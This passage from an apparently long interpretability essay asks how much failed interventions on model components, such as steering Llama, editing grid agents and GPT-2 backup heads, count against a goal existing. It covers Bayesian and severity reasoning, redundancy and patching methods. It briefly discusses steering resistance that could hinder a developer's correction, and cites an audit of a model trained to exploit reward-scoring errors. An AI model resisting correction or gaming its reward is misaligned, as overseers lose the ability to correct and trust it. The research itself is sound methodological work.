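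Restarts became more common and more successful when the steering stopped, so they don't depend on detecting the steering itself. Reading the off-topic text is enough to cause one.

Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. The model might be continuing the sensible text it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes by scoring three kinds of steered text for relevance. Answers written from the beginning scored 8.7, text that continued a clean, on-topic passage scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Having on-topic text to continue therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain from 8.7 to 54.5.

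McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the remaining difference. The model's own words of correction may be more helpful than a generic passage, self-correction may activate other mechanisms, or the model may use the steering as information about what to suppress. The way the episodes were selected could also account for some of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues define steering resistance as a restart that improves the answer. If they chose the 447 episodes by that definition, they had already selected the model's own texts for being good, but not the continuations they compared them with.

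A search for the features responsible found 26 that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas removing random features of similar activity left the rate at 7.9%. The 26 features clearly contribute, but how they do so is less clear. On 20 new questions, removing only the 8 that respond more to on-topic text reduced restarts about as much as removing the other 18. That is odd if the set detects off-topic text, though these tests had only about 240 trials each.

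Three quarters of the restarts still happened after all 26 features were removed. Other features may have the same effect, or most restarts may never have depended on these 26. The failure to stop them is no evidence that the model was determined to restart.

### Three kinds of recovery

A system can recover from an intervention within a single pass through the network, while writing a text, or by acting again in its environment. Each kind of recovery also occurs in something we have no reason to think has the goal in question.

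| Where recovery happens | What makes it possible | A case without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Within one pass | Later components receive different inputs | A network that completes a fact |
| Across generated text | The model reads what it has already written | A model that has learned to write restarts |
| In an environment | The agent sees the result of its last action | Someone following signposts |

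Repair within a single forward pass is the weakest evidence of a goal. Networks repair even simple factual recall, as in the Hydra effect, and nobody thinks a model that names Honus Wagner's sport has a goal of saying "baseball". When LayerNorm rescales the remaining signal, or a component that was suppressing the answer weakens, the recovery is as automatic as a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. A backup component that takes over from a disabled one is more like a frog using its left leg when it can't use its right, but GPT-2 small has such backups even for copying a name, so having them is not strong evidence of a goal.

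If repair counts as serving a goal of predicting the next token, then every network that repairs its predictions has that goal, whatever else it does. Nagel objected similarly to counting the marble as goal-directed, because the term would then apply to almost everything and so distinguish nothing. Attributing this goal to a network also wouldn't help us find out whether a particular agent has a particular target. An agent's representation of its target may well repair itself, but so might its representation of the walls, and we would need other evidence to know which was the target.

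Recovery across text can be a learned habit of writing. McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of answers that go astray, admit it and start again. The more of these examples they included, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic also raised that model's restart rate, from 7.4% to 31.7%.

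An agent that acts repeatedly can use the new information it gets from each action. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B grids in which a locked door blocked the way to the goal. It fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 trials. About 1% of its moves were wrong, so it must have recovered from those errors. Rotating or reflecting the ordinary grids, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to its performance. This is good evidence of persistence and plasticity, and fetching a key can be a detour like Romeo's. But the prompt kept the goal in place from one move to the next, so nothing inside the model had to preserve it.

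Looking again also lets an agent correct for an edit that lasts only one step, which is a reason to repeat edits throughout a game, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. But this kind of recovery can be very simple. If every junction in a maze has a signpost to the exit, anyone who follows the signs will get out, wherever they start and whatever wrong turns they take. An agent that had memorised a move toward the exit for each square would recover just as well.

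### One outcome by varied means

If we move the exit, an agent that has memorised its moves will still go to the old place, while one that is trying to get out will change course. Recovery is evidence of a goal when it leads to the same outcome after unrelated disturbances, adjusts when that outcome moves, and finds another route when we block the usual one. It should also stop once the outcome is secure. Suppose an experimenter removes a component that adds 2.0 to a score, then adds the 2.0 back just before the output. A counterweight that responds only to the missing component will still stop pushing the score down, and the score will overshoot. A system that was tracking the score itself would make no adjustment, because the score had already been restored.

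Llama's restarts show part of this pattern. They occur when the model is steered towards many unrelated topics, and the successful ones return to whichever question the user asked. But McKenzie and colleagues counted only one means of recovery, the explicit restart, and they did not change the question halfway through an answer to see which one the model returned to. The restarts therefore suggest at most that the model is trying to answer the question in its prompt, not that it has a motive that persists between conversations. The researchers also did not test steering towards harmful content or towards honesty, where resistance would matter most because it could hinder a developer's correction as easily as an attack.

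Failure to recover is also weak evidence that a goal is absent. A system can have a goal it can never reach, as people did when they searched for the Holy Grail. It may also be unable to recover because the disturbance is too large. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on systems that tend towards a target state, points out that a ball rolls to the centre of a valley only if it starts inside the valley, and that even a very robust system has a limit like this. Llama restarted less often when the steering was very strong, because by then it could hardly write a coherent sentence.

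Steering Llama with the feature for body positions ruined its entire first attempt to explain probability, but someone who read only the end of the answer, which was about probability, might think the feature had no effect. The same model restarts more often when it isn't steered and only has the off-topic text in its context, but that reader might instead think Llama resisted the steering because it had a goal of explaining probability.

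## How far should a failed intervention lower confidence that a goal exists?

Suppose a researcher thinks it as likely as not that the grid agent has the goal of reaching the marked square. She edits channel C, and the agent walks to the square as before. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply the odds that the goal exists by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of no effect if the goal exists ÷ chance of no effect if it does not).

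The ratio is one minus the experiment's power, divided by one minus its false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is the probability that the edit changes the agent's behaviour even though there is no goal, perhaps by damaging something else.

These numbers are illustrative. With power of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or 0.74. Even odds become 0.74 to 1, so her confidence falls only from 0.50 to 0.42. With power of 0.95 and the same false-positive rate, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, and her confidence falls to 0.05.

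| Power | Confidence after no effect, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Someone who has watched the agent find the square in hundreds of new mazes might reasonably start with 0.9 confidence that it has that goal, and even a null result from a very powerful experiment would leave her at about one in three. *When and How to Interpret Null Results in NIBS* (de Graaf and Sack, 2018) gives similar advice about brain stimulation, in which researchers apply magnetic pulses or weak currents to part of the brain and look for a change in performance. If a null result contradicts a well-supported theory, de Graaf and Sack would first suspect a weak experiment, but a null result on a new question can change beliefs more.

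In the top row, the power equals the false-positive rate, so the researcher learns nothing. This can also happen at higher power. Random edits, for example, sent the Sokoban agent the long way round in about 30% of levels. If an edit's power and false-positive rate are both 0.3, its failure is no evidence for or against the goal. If agents with goals compensate for damage better than those without, the power could be lower than the false-positive rate, and a failure would then slightly raise confidence that the goal exists.

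Power is also easy to overestimate, because it depends on whether the intervention reached the right place. De Graaf and Sack describe a comparison of ways to aim magnetic stimulation. Researchers needed 5 participants to get a significant effect when they scanned each person's brain for the relevant area, but 47 when they aimed by a landmark on the scalp.

### Absence of evidence

If a change in the agent's behaviour would have raised the researcher's confidence in the goal, the lack of a change must lower it, though perhaps by very little. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally. For example, failing to find a fossil intermediate between two living species is only very slight evidence against their having a common ancestor, because so few animals fossilise. If a search had one chance in a hundred of finding such a fossil given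 common ancestry, and no chance otherwise, an unsuccessful search would lower confidence in common ancestry from 0.50 to 0.497.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that absence counts as evidence when we strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the deep past seldom have such expectations, yet they use absences as evidence. Brewer thinks they are right to do so because an absence gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect a theory with what we should observe. A weak null result can be used in the same way. At a power of 0.3, the failed edit of C is weak evidence about whether the goal exists, but it is a good reason to check whether another channel marks the square.

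### Failures that share a cause

Repeating a weak experiment can make it informative if the failures are independent. Five such failures at a power of 0.3 multiply the odds by 0.74 five times, which lowers confidence that the goal exists from 0.50 to about 0.18.

Failures in the same network often share a cause. Suppose that, if the agent has the goal, there is a 74% chance that a second channel also marks the square and keeps the agent on course whatever anyone does to C. Its behaviour then changes only by accident, 5% of the time. There is a 26% chance that C is the only carrier, in which case editing it always works. The power is still

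0.74 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.30.

The first failure rules out the possibility that only C carries the goal. The agent either has the goal and a second copy of it, or has no goal. Under both hypotheses, any further edit to C will fail 95% of the time, so confidence that the goal exists stays at 0.42 however many more edits fail.

In a milder case, there is a 50% chance of a second copy, and without one each edit works 55% of the time. The power of a single edit is again 0.30, but five failures bring confidence down to 0.34. Further failures could never bring it below one third, because they aren't evidence against a second copy. If Arghal and colleagues had treated their 456 failed patches as independent tests with power of 0.3, they would have calculated odds of more than 10⁶⁰ to 1 against a dependence that the model's moves plainly showed.

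The null result is stronger evidence against the narrower claim that C alone carries the goal. Before the edit, the researcher in the 74% case gave a probability of 0.13 to "the agent has the goal and C alone carries it", 0.37 to "it has the goal and a second copy", and 0.50 to "it has no goal". After the null result, these probabilities are 0, 0.42 and 0.58. She can reject the first claim, but her confidence that the agent has the goal falls only from 0.50 to 0.42.

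### Has the experiment tested "no goal" severely?

Some statisticians would not assign a probability to "the agent has a goal". Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, asks how well a test has probed a claim rather than how probable the claim is. On this view, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. The probability of that worse fit is the severity with which the claim passes the test.

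Mayo and Spanos (2006) find a forerunner of this idea in the work of Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern statistical testing. Neyman wrote in the 1950s that failing to reject a hypothesis justifies accepting it only if the test had a large chance, say 0.95, of detecting an appreciable error. An experiment with power of 0.3 is far below that standard.

Their own measure also depends on the actual result, so two results that are both "not significant" can support very different conclusions. In their example, a test of whether an average exceeds 12 counts only readings above 12.4 as significant. If the true average were 12.2, the test would detect the difference just 16.9% of the time. But if the reading is 11.8, the claim that the average is no more than 12.2 passes with high severity, because a true average of 12.2 would have given a higher reading 97.7% of the time. If the reading is 12.3 instead,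 the claim that the average is no more than 12.1 passes with a severity of only 0.16.

Suppose the researcher edits channel C at 20 independent junctions and the agent never changes its turn. If the edit changed 10% of turns, she would have seen at least one change with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. The claim that the edit changes fewer than 10% of turns therefore passes with a severity of 0.88, while the claim that it changes fewer than 1% passes with a severity of only 0.18.

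*Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of when a model's internal representations begin to affect its output, reports that the smallest effect it could distinguish from zero rose from about 0.004 in a model with 160 million weights to 0.033 in one with 12 billion. A null result in the larger model is therefore compatible with an effect about eight times as large as the smallest one detectable in the smaller model.

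These severities all concern the effect of editing C. "The agent has no goal" is a different claim. If we extend the idea of severity to that claim, its severity is the chance that the edit would have changed the agent's behaviour if the agent did have the goal. That chance is 0.3, and testing more junctions won't raise it if a second channel marks the square. Mayo counts wrongly linking statistical measurements to substantive claims among the main mistakes researchers must guard against.

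Even with Bayesian statistics, evidence that an intervention had no effect doesn't show that its target is unimportant. De Graaf and Sack invented data for 40 people whose reaction times were much the same with real and sham brain stimulation. The Bayes factor was 5.9, meaning that the data were 5.9 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it had one. This is moderate evidence that stimulation made no difference, but the brain area might still matter if the pulses missed it or other areas compensated. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that, in language models, what a Bayes factor implies about causes depends on the design of the intervention, and that an effect of zero should not automatically be taken to mean that a representation is absent.

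Mayo also warns against comparing a claim with too few rivals. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it is poor evidence that exactly 90% of swans are white, because other percentages would explain it too. A researcher who compares "no goal" only with "C alone carries the goal" makes this mistake. The failed edit looks like decisive evidence against a goal only because she has left out the possibility that the goal has several carriers.

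Probability and severity can give quite different impressions of the same null result. A sceptic who starts out 95% confident that a goal doesn't exist will be 96% confident after one failed intervention with a power of 0.3, even though the experiment has barely tested that claim. However, *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity has problems too, because it doesn't converge as samples grow unless the threshold for a severe test also changes with sample size.

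### Why does one success count for more than one failure?

Suppose the edit had sent the agent to the bottom right corner. The researcher would multiply her odds by 6, the power (0.3) divided by the false-positive rate (0.05), and her confidence would rise from 0.50 to 0.86. A failure would lower it only from 0.50 to 0.42. One clean success shows that some route leads from the component to the behaviour, but ruling out the goal requires excluding every route.

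*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, states this asymmetry as a rule. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because it covers one intervention, at one place and one strength, with one outcome measure.

These numbers are asymmetric because the power is low. With power of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, a success multiplies the odds by 19 and a failure divides them by 19. If an experiment covered nearly every route, its failure would count as much as its success.

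A success does not by itself establish a goal, though. A false-positive rate of 0.05 may be reasonable if the alternative is that C does nothing, but not if the alternative is that the agent has a simple habit of turning towards whatever C marks. Editing C would redirect an agent with that habit as often as one with a goal, so the success would not favour a goal over a habit. Experimenters can also control an agent's behaviour without touching any goal, as they did when they edited the channels that pass on a Sokoban agent's next action.

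*What Would Falsify It?* requires a positive result to pass a control in which the experimenter makes a comparable edit in another direction. The contrast between the two conditions must also pick out the variable that the claim names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. When its authors did this for probing, some apparent discoveries disappeared and many effects shrank.

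A goal should also produce the same end in unfamiliar conditions, and Joshi and colleagues point out that interventions which seem effective on standard tests often fail when conditions change. An edit that redirects the agent in one set of mazes shows that C affects its route there. To show that C carries a target, the edit would also have to work in mazes with different walls, where reaching the corner takes a different series of turns.

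### Do hidden copies make goals unfalsifiable?

A critic can reply that this reasoning makes the claim that a goal exists impossible to refute. Whenever an intervention fails, a defender of the claim can say that an unedited copy carried the goal, and a network has far more sets of components than anyone can test. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that every hypothesis has a rival on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". The claim that there is a copy wherever nobody has looked is a rival of this kind. It would fit any failed intervention, so fitting a particular failure is no evidence for it.

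Researchers sometimes explain a failed intervention by suggesting that the brain compensated. *No effects of 1 Hz offline TMS on performance* reports that magnetic stimulation did not affect how well people played a game that tests their ability to stop an action. It suggests that the brain may have compensated and leaves this for future studies to investigate, but also mentions imprecise aim and differences between people. Compensation may well have occurred, but stimulating an area that plays no part in the game would have produced the same result, so the result gives no reason to think that the brain compensated rather than that the area was irrelevant.

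The critic can add that perfect hidden copies should be uncommon, since even Mueller concedes that the effects of several components usually add up. If the agent makes the same turn after the intervention but prefers it less strongly, hidden copies are a plausible explanation. If its scores are also unchanged, the believer has to claim that there was a complete substitute or an exact repair, which is less likely.

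This objection succeeds against anyone who mentions copies only after a failure and never looks for them. Appealing to redundancy is legitimate when the believer says in advance which components hold the copies and what removing them together will do. For example, she might predict that the agent will be unable to find the square if she clears both C and channel 12, but will still find it if she clears C and an unrelated channel. If the agent still finds the square after she clears C and channel 12, her hypothesis about those two channels is false, and she can't save it by citing more redundancy.

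Physicists faced a similar choice over Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Mayo recounts that defenders of Newton proposed many other explanations for the bending seen during eclipses, and that many of these fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Their proposals were legitimate because researchers could test each one separately, but all of them failed those tests.

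Each added copy also costs prior probability. Suppose the researcher divides her initial 0.5 for the goal so that half of it goes to exactly one carrier, a quarter to two, an eighth to three, and so on. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that she knows the order in which the network would use additional carriers, and that the behaviour changes if and only if she removes all of them. If removing the first *k* candidates together has no effect, only the versions with more than *k* carriers survive, and her confidence in the goal is

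0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ ÷ (0.5 × 2⁻ᵏ + 0.5) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2ᵏ).

Her confidence that the goal exists falls to 0.33 after she removes one candidate, 0.20 after two, 0.11 after three and 0.03 after five. She can always propose another copy, but she then has to rely on a version of the hypothesis that she thought less likely at the start.

The halving is a guess, and the evidence of redundancy in trained networks may justify giving several carriers as much initial probability as one. Early failures would then lower her confidence less. But she has to choose those probabilities before the experiment. If she raises the initial probability of hidden copies after every failure just to keep her confidence at 0.5, she is no longer using the results as evidence.

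### What if there is no fact about the goal?

These calculations assume that the agent either has the goal or doesn't. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure this objectively, and that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If a researcher could edit that mouse's idea of cheese, its search might continue unchanged, yet it would still, in a sense, be looking for cheese.

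The problem is worse if the animal has no internal representation of its goal. El-Gaby and colleagues found in an experiment that mice represent their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that mice need not represent the goal explicitly to reach it. No method, however powerful, would find a "goal" component in an animal without such a representation.

On this view, the failed edit of C is evidence against a model in which a variable stored in C directs the agent's steps. Describing the agent as trying to reach the marked square remains just as useful, since that description still predicts where the agent will walk. Rajcic and Søgaard remark that "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", although it may be evidence that the modelling framework is inadequate.

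Rajcic and Søgaard's own argument depends partly on a null result, however. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But the weights determine what a network does, so if the two groups behaved differently, the weights must have contained some information about the task that the classifiers missed. To judge how strongly the classifiers' failure supports the conclusion, we would need to know how likely they were to succeed if networks did encode goals directly.

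Someone who shares Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts can still use Bayes' rule by changing the hypothesis from "the agent has the goal" to "a model with an internal target predicts this agent's responses to new edits better than a model without one". The more power the edit of C had, the more its failure still lowers confidence in the hypothesis, and the possibility of unedited copies matters just as much. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools in this way, as long as researchers state their models' assumptions and apply the models only where they fit.

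## Which experiments would make a negative result count?

The failed edit of channel C would be stronger evidence if the researcher had also looked for components that could compensate for the edit, and had shown that her method detects goals in networks known to have them. Researchers have methods for parts of both tasks, but have tested most of them on single-word prediction rather than on agents.

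### Removing a second component after the first

In July 2026 Gong and colleagues published a search for backups called conditional co-ablation. The researcher starts from a set of components, S, that she already thinks important. She removes every other component from the intact network, one at a time, and measures the effect on the output. Then she removes S and, with S still missing, goes through the other components again. The score of a component *u* is the growth in its effect:

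score of *u* = effect of removing *u* once S is gone − effect of removing *u* from the intact network.

An effect is measured as the variance, across possible next tokens, of the change in each token's score, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigned high probability. The subtraction removes any importance the component already had.

Measurements of the intact network can't always do this job, however clever they are. Suppose that

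output = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*,

where *q* is 1 while S is present and 0 once it is gone, and *b* is the activation of a backup, which is 1. Another component, *n*, also has an activation of 1 but no connection to the output. While S is present, the formula multiplies *b* by zero. Removing *b* or *n* changes nothing, and nudging either of them slightly changes nothing, so any score built from a component's activation, gradient and single ablation must rate the two the same. Once S is gone, the output equals *b*. Removing *b* now takes it from 1 to 0, while removing *n* still does nothing.

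Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 small's name movers. They removed the three main heads and ranked the other 141 to see whether the eight known backups came near the top. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best ranking based on the intact network scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting anything, scored 0.758. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage at about the same depth. When they removed the 16 best matches instead of the name movers, the score fell to 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage.

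The recovered heads also make the known circuit more complete. If a circuit is complete, removing the name movers should lower its margin by as much as it lowers the whole model's. The two drops differed by 0.47 for the circuit without backups, by 0.30 with the eight documented backups, and by 0.24 with the eight top-ranked heads. Choosing heads simply by their effect after the removal reduced the difference to 0.18. But knocking out those heads changed the model's answers quite differently from knocking out the documented backups, so a smaller difference does not prove that the chosen heads are the right ones.

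Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms in GPT-2 small, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads selected with the ranking mattered far more than random ones, but a gradient method did slightly better on average.

Conditional co-ablation also needs a first set to remove, and it can miss the most redundant cases. If three channels mark the square and any one is enough, then after the researcher clears C, clearing either of the others still changes nothing, so neither effect has grown. She has to clear two of the three before the effect of the last one appears.

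### Freezing the components that could respond

A component's growing importance does not establish that it repaired anything. To check, Gong and colleagues repeated the test they had used on the documented backups, but froze the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

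On the grid agent, this means clearing C while holding a suspected backup channel at its earlier values, the same intervention that separated preemption from overdetermination in the two-channel example. If the agent still finds the square, there may be other backups, or there may be a copy that was active from the start. Freezing such a copy keeps it at the value that guides the agent.

Freezing everything after C would leave only C's direct effect on the output, which may be close to zero for a channel that marks a target. In a retargeting experiment, it would also hold the components that determine the turn at their values for the old target, so the edit would fail regardless of what information C carried.

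Path patching is a more selective version that passes a change in one component to only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching can't distinguish: A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Only the second has a direct path from A to the output, so patching that path alone separates them. For the grid agent, the researcher could send the edited values of C straight to the components that determine the turn and send the original values everywhere else, but she has to know which components determine the turn.

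### Patching in both directions

Testing for active copies requires patching in both directions, as Chen and colleagues did to look for OR gates in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the logic using two components, A and B, that feed into a third. The researcher can corrupt A in a run that works, or restore A in a run where both are corrupted.

| Gate | Spoil A in a working run | Restore A in a spoiled run |
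|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour stops | No change |
| OR | No change | Behaviour returns |

Restoring therefore reveals two channels that each suffice to guide the agent, even if both were active all along, which freezing can't do.

Patching single components in both directions still misses some arrangements. Suppose there are two copies of the target and each copy needs two channels, so that the agent finds the square if A and B both work or if D and E both work. Spoiling A has no effect because D and E still work, and restoring A alone has no effect because B is still spoiled. The same is true of the other three channels, so all eight single patches fail, although the four channels together carry the target.

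The spoiled run must also have no target at all, rather than a different one. If its grid has the mark in the bottom right corner, restoring the old location in channel A leaves channel B pointing at the corner, and the agent has two conflicting targets. Arghal and colleagues patched GPT-OSS-20B in both directions, but every grid contained a goal, so neither direction was a restoration as the table defines it. Patching into a grid with no G would have been better. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from their mazes before moving its supposed location, which may partly explain their greater success.

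### Fast estimates and effects that cancel

Patching each component separately soon becomes expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch as

(patched activation − original activation) × gradient,

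where the gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. Two forward runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once.

The gradient shortcut can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to a score directly and subtracts 0.95 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. A researcher who tests components in order of estimated effect would probably stop before reaching this neuron.

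The corrected version, AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the estimates. In a 12-layer network, blocking the layer that cancels our neuron gives an estimate of 1.00, while blocking most of the others still gives 0.0025. The average, about 0.09, is inaccurate but large enough for someone to notice the neuron and patch it properly. AtP\* also recomputes attention exactly in places where the gradient is close to zero but a real change would have a large effect.

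Kramár and colleagues add a check that is especially suited to negative results. They patch random subsets of the components that the method rated unimportant, and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. They start by assuming that they have missed an effect of at least a certain size, rather than making the usual statistical assumption of no effect, and reject that assumption only if the data make it implausible. Researchers can then state how large a missed effect could still be.

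Redundancy weakens this guarantee, because the check assumes that effects roughly add up. Suppose each random subset includes each channel with probability 0.01, and that C and one other channel can replace each other. Only 1% of the subsets that contain C also contain its partner, so C's estimated effect is 1% of what removing both would do. Dormant backups cause a similar problem for the gradients, which can be zero. Gong and colleagues got the 0.665 score by applying AtP\* to the intact GPT-2 small. They got 0.938 by applying it before and after removing the name movers and using the difference. The improvement came from removing the name movers, and a researcher can combine that step with any method of estimating effects that she has enough compute to run.

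### Doses and continuous measures

An edit can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose C has the value 3 when the target is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. Setting C to 2.5 when the target is on the right is a dose of 0.5 on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use. That is only a quarter of the way from the normal value (1) to the opposite one (−1), too small a change to expect the agent to turn round. By testing several doses, the researcher can see whether the agent's preference shifts steadily towards the left without reaching it, or doesn't move at all.

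Stronger doses can sometimes overcome unedited copies. In the earlier example of five averaged copies, the agent still turned right when one copy was set to 0. Setting that copy to −2 lowers the average to 0.4, and the agent turns left. But that is a dose of −5, far beyond −1, where Ahmad and colleagues saw responses level off. An agent that holds its course at −5 may have stopped responding to the channel.

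Their models with two core neurons gave a more useful sign of shared work. At low doses, weakening both neurons together changed the later components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone. They attribute the excess to the untouched neuron, which still carries part of the signal when the researcher weakens only one. They also found that later components responded more strongly when their input weights aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. A researcher could therefore use the weights to list likely responders before intervening. However, the alignment predicted each component's ordinary contribution about as well, so the list would also include components that don't compensate.

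A graded intervention needs a graded measure. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two output scores most, because components add to scores directly. The effect on a probability depends on where it started, so adding 2 to a score can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For the grid agent, the natural measure is the score for turning towards the old target minus the score for turning towards the new one, at junctions where the two turns differ.

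The difference between two answers' scores can also mislead. A patch that damages the network indiscriminately tends to make its scores more even, which shrinks the difference just as a successful edit would. Checking each score separately helps, since a real change of target should raise the score for the new turn as well as lower the score for the old one.

### Dormant routes

Some patches change behaviour through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x* to its output by way of three units:

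units = (*x*, 0, *x*), and output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit).

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 on every input, though it would affect the output if it changed. Suppose we patch a run with input 1 using the value from a run with input 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as it would be for input 5. The patch achieves this without changing the third unit, because the difference in the first unit between the two runs causes the patch to change the second unit from 0 to 2.

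They found something similar in GPT-2 small. An automatic search among the neurons of one layer produced a direction that seemed to record which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's margin by 46.7%, although patching all of the layer's neurons at once moved the margin 8% the wrong way. They then split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights ignore and a remainder. The ignored part did nothing by itself, and the remainder reduced the margin by only 13.5%. A direction found in the residual stream passed the same test, reducing the margin by 141% whole and by 128% without the ignored part. (Above 100%, the model comes to prefer the wrong name on average.)

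Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information, and that the proposed test would also rule out sound directions. When they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which does carry the signal, and remove the ignored part, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8.

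This counterexample depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing the ignored part leaves a direction shorter than length 1, but Makelov and colleagues' formula for a patch requires length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the shortfall worse, but in this network rescaling removes the shortfall, and the output is 5. The output is also 5 for the misleading direction, because in a network with one output, removing the ignored part leaves the same direction in both cases. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. In GPT-2 small, the test did separate the two directions.

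Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about measurement. The direction that shifted the margin by 46.7% changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, and they count that as finding nothing. They note that a patch can halve a margin by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, and that three with this much influence would together reliably change the answer. Each group is right about what its own measure detects, and both conclude that this layer's neurons contribute little to the model's normal handling of name order.

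A researcher can misread a failed intervention because of how she chose the component. If she searched for a direction that redirects the agent, she may have found a dormant route. When removing the whole layer then has no effect, she might conclude that the agent has no target, even though the layer never carried it. Patching the whole component as well as the chosen direction within it is a quick check for this problem. If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole component, the difference needs explaining.

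### Planted goals as positive controls

Even if all of these checks pass, the researcher still doesn't know the experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting a goal that is there. To estimate it, she needs a positive control, meaning networks that certainly have the goal. She could train 20 agents to seek a particular target, apply the same procedure she used on the original agent, and count how often behaviour stays the same. If it stays the same in 6 of the 20, the procedure's miss rate is about 30%, though with so few agents the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Even 20 detections out of 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of 14%. She would need 59 in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 5%. She should also apply the procedure to agents trained without the target to estimate its false-positive rate.

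Language models with planted objectives already exist. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score its answers during training, and three of four teams that had not been told the objective identified it. This result measures how well investigators with a range of tools can discover an objective. Measuring the miss rate for interventions would instead require someone to edit or remove the objective's supposed carrier in many such models and count the failures.

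Gong and colleagues come closer to the right design, but they planted backups rather than goals. In a simulation with 100 dormant backups and 100 inert components, conditional co-ablation ranked a backup above an inert component 90% of the time, compared with 42% for a score based on the intact state. With noisier measurements, the rate for conditional co-ablation fell to 63%. Mueller recommends developing methods on small networks deliberately built with redundant causes before moving to large models.

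A variable that a model is known to use can serve as a rougher control. GPT-2 small uses the order of the names in its sentence. Wu and colleagues changed its answer as predicted in about 70% of cases by patching one direction in the residual stream after the layer where this information mostly appears. When they searched for a direction inside any single attention head of that layer, the rate was 0%, and it stayed below 20% for the two most important heads together. Testing heads one at a time would therefore have missed a variable that the model uses.

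A positive control is informative only if it is about as redundant as the system under test. The robots that receive the direction to their goal through one known channel would be too easy a test, because reversing that channel almost completely destroyed their behaviour. A goal added in a short final stage of training may also be encoded in fewer places than one that developed throughout training. It would help to plant the same goal in several ways, for instance by training some agents with random channels switched off, and to report the miss rate for each.

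### What it costs to remove more

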